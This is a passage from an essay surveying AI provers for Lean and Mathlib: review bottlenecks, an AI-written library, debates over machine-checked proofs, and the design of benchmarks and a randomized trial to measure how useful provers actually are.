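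Mathlib's standards cover generality, ease of maintenance and fit with the rest of the library, and the guide says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code misses them "by a large margin". For example, the theorem that ab ≤ 1 for two real numbers whose squares add up to 2 is too specific to be of much use in Mathlib. The library has the more general `two_mul_le_add_sq`, which states that 2ab ≤ a² + b² in a wide range of number systems and gives the contest result in one step. A prover that only has to prove the given theorem doesn't need to look for the general version.

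Anyone may comment on a contribution, and official reviewers can recommend it, but a maintainer has to give final approval. According to the guide, contributors can expect a first review within a few weeks, or sooner for small changes. In September 2025 Mathlib had just under 2,000 open contributions. Rothgang counts 28 people who can accept material, which works out to about 70 contributions per person. Most of these people are volunteers with other work to do.

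Anthropic's formalization would overwhelm this process. Even without the boilerplate, it would make 3,500 contributions of 3,000 lines each, and 3,000 lines is far too many for a reviewer to check at once. The guide warns that if a newcomer submits AI-written code without learning Lean, the maintainers spend more effort on it than the code is worth. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the same imbalance for maintainers of ordinary open-source software.

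### An AI-written library

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build a large library without using human reviewers' time on code. Its supporters include the Mathlib Initiative, academic and industry groups, and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. People write and review its roadmaps, which set out what mathematics to formalize and in what order. AI agents write all the mathematical code and review one another's work. The library includes Axiom's classification theorem.

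The reviewing agents follow instructions written by people. They look for misstated definitions, theorems that are true only because their assumptions are contradictory, and contributions that shift a difficulty elsewhere without resolving it. They also assess generality, naming and documentation, and check whether the code duplicates existing work. A contribution can add at most 3,000 lines. Every hour, a program looks for a newer working version of Mathlib, and agents repair whatever that version would break before the library adopts it.

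The case for Tau Ceti is that research-level formalization needs a lot of background, such as the 10,000 lines for the Hodge conjecture, and Mathlib's reviewers can't supply it quickly. If agents can write the background once, in a form others can import, each new project can start much closer to its real subject. Tau Ceti's organizers leave clarifying and curating mathematics to Mathlib and follow its design decisions. They won't submit their code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may adapt it.

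The definitions are again the weak point, and the organizers accept that AI-written ones deserve no trust at first. They hope to build trust as ordinary mathematics does, by proving more theorems about each definition and connecting it to other subjects until a mistake would probably have been found. This is the M₁₁ check on a larger scale. It should work well for heavily used definitions and less well for obscure ones, where the only later theorems may come from agents that share the original misunderstanding.

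The AI reviews are less useful the more errors they miss, and GPT-5.2 missed 9% of the errors in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' benchmark audit. It also raised many false alarms, but these would be less of a problem in Tau Ceti, because another agent can answer them. Missed errors are more serious there than in a benchmark, because other files will build on them. If 1% of 10,000 new definitions were wrong and reviewers missed 9% of the mistakes, nine faulty definitions would remain undetected.

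### Is certainty enough?

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a machine-checked proof is effectively useless if people can't read it. They say such a proof conveys a single bit of information, whether it has been verified, and that a student can't learn a technique from it and apply it to another problem. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had already argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read its proof, criticize it and use its ideas elsewhere.

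They also doubt that a formal definition can settle what a theorem is about. By Euler's formula, a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula covers. Lean could have checked a proof for any one definition, but mathematicians learned which definition they wanted by arguing about the cases that failed.

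As a test, DeMillo and Lipton suggest that a company whose AI has solved an important problem should send somebody to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions. This would expose a misstated theorem or a proof that nobody understands, neither of which Lean can detect.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a related declaration by 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, that criticizes AI companies for treating famous problems as benchmarks. When people solved such a problem, they had almost always found new ideas, which others then simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medalists call solving problems a proxy for understanding, and they fear that producing answers in bulk will damage this process of simplifying and teaching new ideas. Their concern resembles the mismatch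 charge against competition scores, since in both cases a measure that worked for people may mean something different for machines. The declaration accepts that AI could improve genuine mathematical study, and it does not say that AI-generated results are worthless.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully absorbed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to take in. For someone who only uses the result, a machine-checked version is an improvement even if it is unreadable. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed with the medalists that understanding is the goal, but noted that universities and journals have for decades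 rewarded researchers for the number of papers they publish.

DeMillo and Lipton are right that verification alone conveys very little about why a theorem is true. How much people learn from the verdict itself depends on how uncertain they were before. In information theory, learning that a claim is true conveys −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability one had already given it. If p was 50%, that is one bit. Buzzard had been 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, so confirmation conveys 0.0014 bits to him, and he says that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the formalization.

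Most of the literature is less secure. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich charts the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 papers posted before August 2026. About 6% had an error that required reworking a central claim, and another 30% had one that was easy to fix. If a new theorem relies on 20 such papers and the errors are independent, the chance that none has a serious error is only about 29% (0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29). Mathematicians can often repair even a serious error, and a later theorem may not use the faulty part. But someone planning to spend years building on those papers could reasonably want machine-checked proofs of their results, readable or not.

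DeMillo and Lipton argue that mathematicians can manage without certainty, since they work happily with results that assume an unproved conjecture. This is a fair description of research but applies less well to software. A company that verifies a program wants to know that it works as intended, and nobody expects to learn a new technique from the proof. Such users need a formal statement that faithfully captures what the program should do and a proof that compiles in reasonable time. Beyond that, the proof's length hardly matters. They also depend entirely on the checker, so developers must harden checkers against proofs that pass without proving the statement.

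Buzzard wants certainty for a different reason. He hopes that machines will soon work through the research literature in his own field, including the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures and results about numbers and symmetry. Some papers there rely on facts that experts supposedly know but nobody has written down. When a formalization succeeds, he needs to know only that it did and what it assumed, but when it fails, a mathematician needs a readable account of the argument to understand the step where it stopped.

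## What would a better test need?

Each weakness of the earlier tests suggests something that a better one should include:

| What went wrong | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| No user was waiting for the proofs | Tasks that somebody wants done |
| Provers saw one statement or one file | The full project, with freedom to add lemmas |
| Some statements were false or too weak | Statements that experts have audited |
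| Solutions were public before training | Tasks newer than the models |
| Budgets had no common unit | A fixed budget, with costs in dollars |
| The best systems reached 100% | Room above the best current score |
| Correct proofs were hard to read or reuse | Grades for quality as well as correctness |
| Scores counted proofs, not work saved | Evidence that people are better off |

A single score can't cover all of this. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, treats solving a benchmark, getting code into a repository, finishing a project and proving something new as different achievements, not steps on one scale. Some of the requirements also conflict, as four recent designs show.

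### Supplying the whole project

*Live Lean Triathlon*, by Cao, Qiu and colleagues, presents 110 theorems, most of them from Wikipedia, as small projects. A prover's files must compile together with the benchmark's own library, which extends Mathlib. The prover has no internet access while it works, so it can't look up a finished proof.

The benchmark has three types of task, which differ in how much help the prover gets. One of its theorems is Banach and Mazur's result that every separable normed space (roughly, one that isn't too large) fits inside the space of continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1, with all distances preserved. The prover may receive only this statement in Lean, or it may also receive either a sketch, which lists the main lemmas in Lean with `sorry` in place of their proofs, or a blueprint in ordinary language.

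Cao and colleagues tested three models on 20 of the theorems. Claude Opus 4.7 proved 14 with a sketch, 14 with a blueprint and 8 with neither. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude with either kind of help, at a lower cost but much more slowly. With no help, it eventually proved more theorems than Claude did with a sketch. A test that used only sketches would not have shown that DeepSeek was much better at working from a bare statement. The sample is small, so a score of 14 out of 20 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

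Real blueprints may also be less helpful than the benchmark's. While preparing the benchmark, Cao and colleagues had an agent attempt the theorems and rewrote informal proofs whose gaps or ambiguities had made it fail. When Poiroux and colleagues gave provers the blueprints of real projects, scores barely improved.

Usually nobody is waiting for a Lean proof of Wikipedia's well-known theorems. Mistral AI based its FLTEval benchmark on work that people did want, the contributions to Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem. For each contribution, the model has to complete all the proofs and write any new definitions correctly. This is closer to a contributor's job than filling one gap, because the model has to decide how to express a concept as well as prove things about it.

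In the first FLTEval results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 and cost $1,650 to run on the full benchmark, while the original Leanstral scored 21.9 and cost $18. In July 2026, Mistral AI reported that Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9 with one attempt and 43.2 with eight. It also solved 87% of PutnamBench with eight attempts per problem, so there seems to be much more room for improvement on project work than on competition problems.

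The score for eight attempts is harder to interpret than it would be on PutnamBench. Lean can pick out one correct proof among eight, but a person may have to read all eight definitions to find a correct one. Mistral AI doesn't explain in its two announcements how FLTEval grades definitions or how many contributions it includes. A grader could put the model's definition into the project and check whether the later theorems still have proofs. FLTEval also draws on a public repository, so newer models may have trained on the accepted answers.

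### Keeping the problems secret

A private test avoids most of this leakage. For *FormalProofBench* (also known as ProofBench), Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected 200 unpublished formalizations of problems from textbooks and graduate qualifying exams. Six experienced Lean users wrote the statements, and at least one other person reviewed each statement. Models get up to 40 turns per problem. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5% of the problems.

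The benchmark now has a public half and a private half of 100 problems each. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) gives the scores on the private half as of 29 October, which include these:

| System | Solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 | 6 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 | 8 minutes |
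| Aleph | 100% | $9.35 | 18 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | $0.23 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | $1.71 | 5 minutes |
| Aristotle | 86% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | $0.78 | 15 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 | 16% | $0.14 | 7 minutes |

Keeping the problems secret did not prevent models from saturating the benchmark. Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from earlier versions, but the table shows how quickly models have improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, solved about a quarter of the problems, while the newest models solve all of them. As on PutnamBench, the leaders still differ in cost. Aleph spent about 40 times as much per problem as GPT-6.1 Sol and solved one more.

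The rules also affected some of the scores. With limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, Aleph solved 99 of the 100 problems. Logical Intelligence then asked for limits of $500 and 24 hours, and Aleph solved the last problem for $113. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting anything. Nearly every proof it did submit was correct. Vals AI couldn't turn off Aristotle's web search. Aristotle used it on 60 problems and solved 46 of them, and it solved all 40 of the others without searching. It may have searched mainly when a problem was hard, so these figures don't show how much the web helped.

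Outsiders can't check a private test for errors. A perfect score, as on PutnamBench, shows that none of the formal statements are false, but some may still be weaker than the problems they are meant to express. The problems also become less secret with use, because Vals AI has to send them to the companies whose systems it tests.

One compromise is to publish the statements without the proofs, as Project Numina does in *LiveLeanTriathlon* (2025), the public repository for Cao and colleagues' benchmark. Outsiders can then check the statements, but they can also practice on them. Project Numina thanks Kim Morrison and Kevin Buzzard for finding errors in its formalizations, so outside checking is useful.

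The other compromise is to publish everything once the test is over. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, does this with research problems that people have solved but not yet published. Anyone can then inspect the problems, the answers and the grading, but the organizers need new problems for every round.

### Grading more than correctness

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten such problems in October. The systems wrote proofs for human readers rather than in Lean, but the grading could be adapted to test Lean provers. Referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (how well the proof is written) and attribution (whether it credits earlier work). They did not know which system had written which answer.

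Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), two or three referees scored each submission from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 for correctness. Negative scores discourage guessing. If a wrong answer scores −1, a right one 1 and no answer 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Siege, an Anthropic system running on Claude Opus 5.5, answered five of the ten problems and got three right.

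A test of correctness alone would miss poor exposition and inadequate citations. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, which combines several models, got nine problems right for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra by itself got seven right for $36. But about a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative scores for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations.

MerLean, whose team includes the creators of the Lean prover that solved the entire 2025 Putnam exam, solved four of the ten problems. It also used GPT-6 Astra, which had done better on its own. With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but it is another reason not to assume that success in a contest will carry over.

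The main drawback of this kind of test is how much of the referees' time it takes. Thirty experts met for two days to grade 45 submissions, or about 1.3 days of expert work per submission. In the first batch, which had no formal grading, some answers were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS. Human grades are also less precise than Lean's checks. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best score in the second batch as six or seven out of ten because some answers were borderline.

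Lean proofs would take much less work to grade. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) divides a referee's job into five questions and argues that using a proof assistant answers one of them and part of a second. A Lean benchmark could therefore use the kernel to check proofs and have people grade a random sample for readability, generality and sound definitions. With a sample of 100 proofs, the estimated share meeting a given standard would have a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points.

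### Comparing scores from different dates

A test with new problems in every round resists leakage, but its scores are hard to compare over time. ProofCouncil solved two more problems in October than in the previous batch. It may have improved, or the October problems may have been easier for it. Scores on Live Lean Triathlon will also be hard to compare, because it is due to add 20 statements every six months.

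SorryDB also keeps changing, but Letson and colleagues publish dated snapshots of it that stay fixed. The January 2026 snapshot records the exact version of every file, so a tester can run a new prover on the same tasks years later. By then, however, the prover's training data may include solutions to many of the tasks.

Testers could limit this leakage in three ways. They could use the date of each `sorry` to leave out tasks older than a model's training cutoff. They could exclude whole repositories they suspect were in the training data. They could compute a digital fingerprint of each goal and look for matches in earlier snapshots and known training sets, although this finds exact copies and will usually miss a reworded goal.

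Another remedy is to include the same anchor tasks in every edition. If a new prover does better than an old one on 100 shared tasks, the improvement can't be due to easier tasks. It could still be due to leakage if the anchors are public, so the organizers would have to keep them secret. Outsiders then couldn't inspect them, although the organizers could publish a few with each edition and replace them.

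Letson and colleagues also propose Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. To compare two provers, one can ignore the tasks that both solved or both failed and count those that only one of them solved. The difference between their ratings is then

$$400\log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{tasks only B solved}}{\text{tasks only A solved}}\right).$$

Suppose provers A and B attempt the January tasks, where B alone solves 90 and A alone solves 30. The ratio is 3, so B's rating is about 191 points higher. In July, B and a new prover C attempt a different set of tasks. C alone solves 80 and B alone solves 40, which puts C about 120 points above B. C is therefore about 311 points above A, equivalent to a ratio of 6 (3 × 2), although A and C have never attempted the same task.

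The July tasks can be harder than the January ones without invalidating the comparison. The rating model assumes that a harder task reduces every prover's odds of success by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio.

Letson and colleagues estimated ratings for all the provers and tasks together. Their best agent had a rating of 1,859 and Goedel-Prover-V2 had 1,354. The 505-point gap means that if only one of the two solves a task, the odds are about 18 to 1 that it is the agent.

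But provers have different strengths, as the SorryDB results showed, and the rating model doesn't account for them. The method also needs B to stay the same between January and July, and companies often update or withdraw their models. Finally, a rating shows which prover is better, but both may still be too weak to be useful.

### When nobody knows the highest possible score

Using gaps from real projects makes a test realistic, but nobody knows how many of them can be filled. A prover that solves 30% of the tasks may have failed on most of the solvable ones or on very few. Letson and colleagues suggest estimating the highest possible score by trying to prove the negation of goals that no prover has solved.

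The tester has to negate the whole claim, including its variables and assumptions. For example, suppose the goal is to prove that a + 2 ≤ b for natural numbers a and b with a < b. This holds for 0 and 2 but not for 0 and 1. A prover therefore can't show that the inequality always fails, but it can show that the general claim is false:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : ¬ ∀ a b : ℕ, a < b → a + 2 ≤ b := by
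  intro h
  have bad := h 0 1 (by norm_num)
  omega
```

The proof assumes the general claim, applies it to 0 and 1 to get 0 + 2 ≤ 1, and uses `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, to derive a contradiction.

If provers disproved 100 of the 1,000 goals in SorryDB's January sample, at most 900 could be solved. At least 357 can be, because the tested systems together solved that many. The best agent's 303 solutions would therefore be between 34% and 85% of what was possible. This wide range would narrow as stronger provers settled more of the goals.

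Some goals will stay open because they depend on unfinished definitions. Testers could return to the project a year later to see whether people had proved each goal, changed its statement or abandoned it.

Mistral AI uses negation to look for bugs in software. Its Leanstral 1.5 model inferred properties that programs were meant to have and made four attempts to prove each one. If all four failed, it made four attempts to prove the negation. Across 57 repositories, this flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to real bugs. A disproof shows that a statement is false but not whether the error is in the program or the statement, a distinction that doesn't matter for estimating the maximum score.

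### Measuring usefulness directly

Live Lean Triathlon, FormalProofBench, FLTEval and First Proof all test AI systems working without people. Their scores can help identify which system might be useful, but measuring usefulness directly requires observing users and reviewers.

One measure is the share of a prover's contributions that projects accept. This is easy to count, but projects have different standards, and even a rejected contribution takes up a reviewer's time. Suppose a prover submits 100 contributions and a project accepts 30, each of which saves its author an hour. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the 70 rejected contributions, they lose about 23 hours, and the net saving is about 7 hours. If they also spend an extra 15 minutes on each accepted contribution, the saving disappears. A test should therefore count the hours of everyone involved.

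Asking people how much time they saved is not reliable enough. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. On average, they took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The same trial design would also suit Lean users.

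Such a trial has to prevent people from choosing tasks to suit the tools. A contributor who expects to work without a prover might put off long, routine lemmas, which would make unaided work look faster than it is. Contributors should therefore commit to a list of tasks before learning which ones they may use the prover for.

Besides saving time, a prover may let people finish work they would never have attempted alone, a benefit that a trial with a fixed list of tasks will miss. On the other hand, somebody formalizing a proof to learn the subject may gain little if a prover does it for them.

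### A feasible evaluation

A practical evaluation could start with an automatic comparison of provers and then have people use the best one. The comparison would use about 630 gaps that contributors had recently left in active projects and still wanted filled, with no more than 20 from any one project. A member of each project would check its statements. At ten minutes each, the time a second person took for each PutnamBench problem, the checking would take 105 hours in total.

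Each prover would receive the whole repository and could add files, imports and lemmas, but would have no internet access. The organizers would report how many tasks each prover solved with budgets of $1, $10 and $100 per task, and they would try to disprove the goals that nobody had proved. Afterwards they would publish everything except a set of anchor tasks for the next round.

If a fifth of the tasks are solved by only one of two provers, testing both on the same 630 tasks gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in their scores. Testing them on separate sets of tasks would require 1,400 tasks per prover for the same chance.

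The organizers could also run the same provers on PutnamBench with a spending limit of $1 per problem, at which their scores still differ. Comparing this ranking with the ranking on project tasks would show whether contest scores predict success on those tasks, though not whether they predict time saved. With ten provers, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be at least about 0.65 to be statistically significant.

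To measure that, 40 contributors from several projects would each list ten tasks they planned to do. For half of each person's tasks, chosen at random, they could use the best prover from the automatic comparison. For the other half, they would use their usual tools without any AI prover. The organizers would record:

- The hours that authors and reviewers spent on each task, including repairs after the next Mathlib update. This would be the main measure.
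- The share of tasks that ended in an accepted contribution within 60 days.
- The cost of running the prover.
- Quality grades for a random sample of 100 accepted contributions.

The people grading quality should not know which contributions involved the prover. Because Mathlib requires contributors to disclose their use of AI, its own reviewers would know, so separate graders would need to read anonymous copies.

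The number of tasks needed depends on how much they vary in length. Suppose about two-thirds of them take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical number of hours, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 on a natural-log scale. For an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in time, each group then needs about

$$\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln 0.75)^2}\approx 190$$

tasks. The 400 tasks in the trial would leave a small margin for ones that people abandoned. If the average task took five hours, the contributors would spend about 2,000 hours in total, on work they already planned to do.

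With another 190 tasks, the trial could add a third group, using a prover that had scored higher than the first on contest problems but lower on project tasks. If the second prover saved contributors more time, the contest benchmark would have predicted time savings better than the project benchmark. However, groups of this size would probably be too small to detect a difference between the two provers of much less than 25%.
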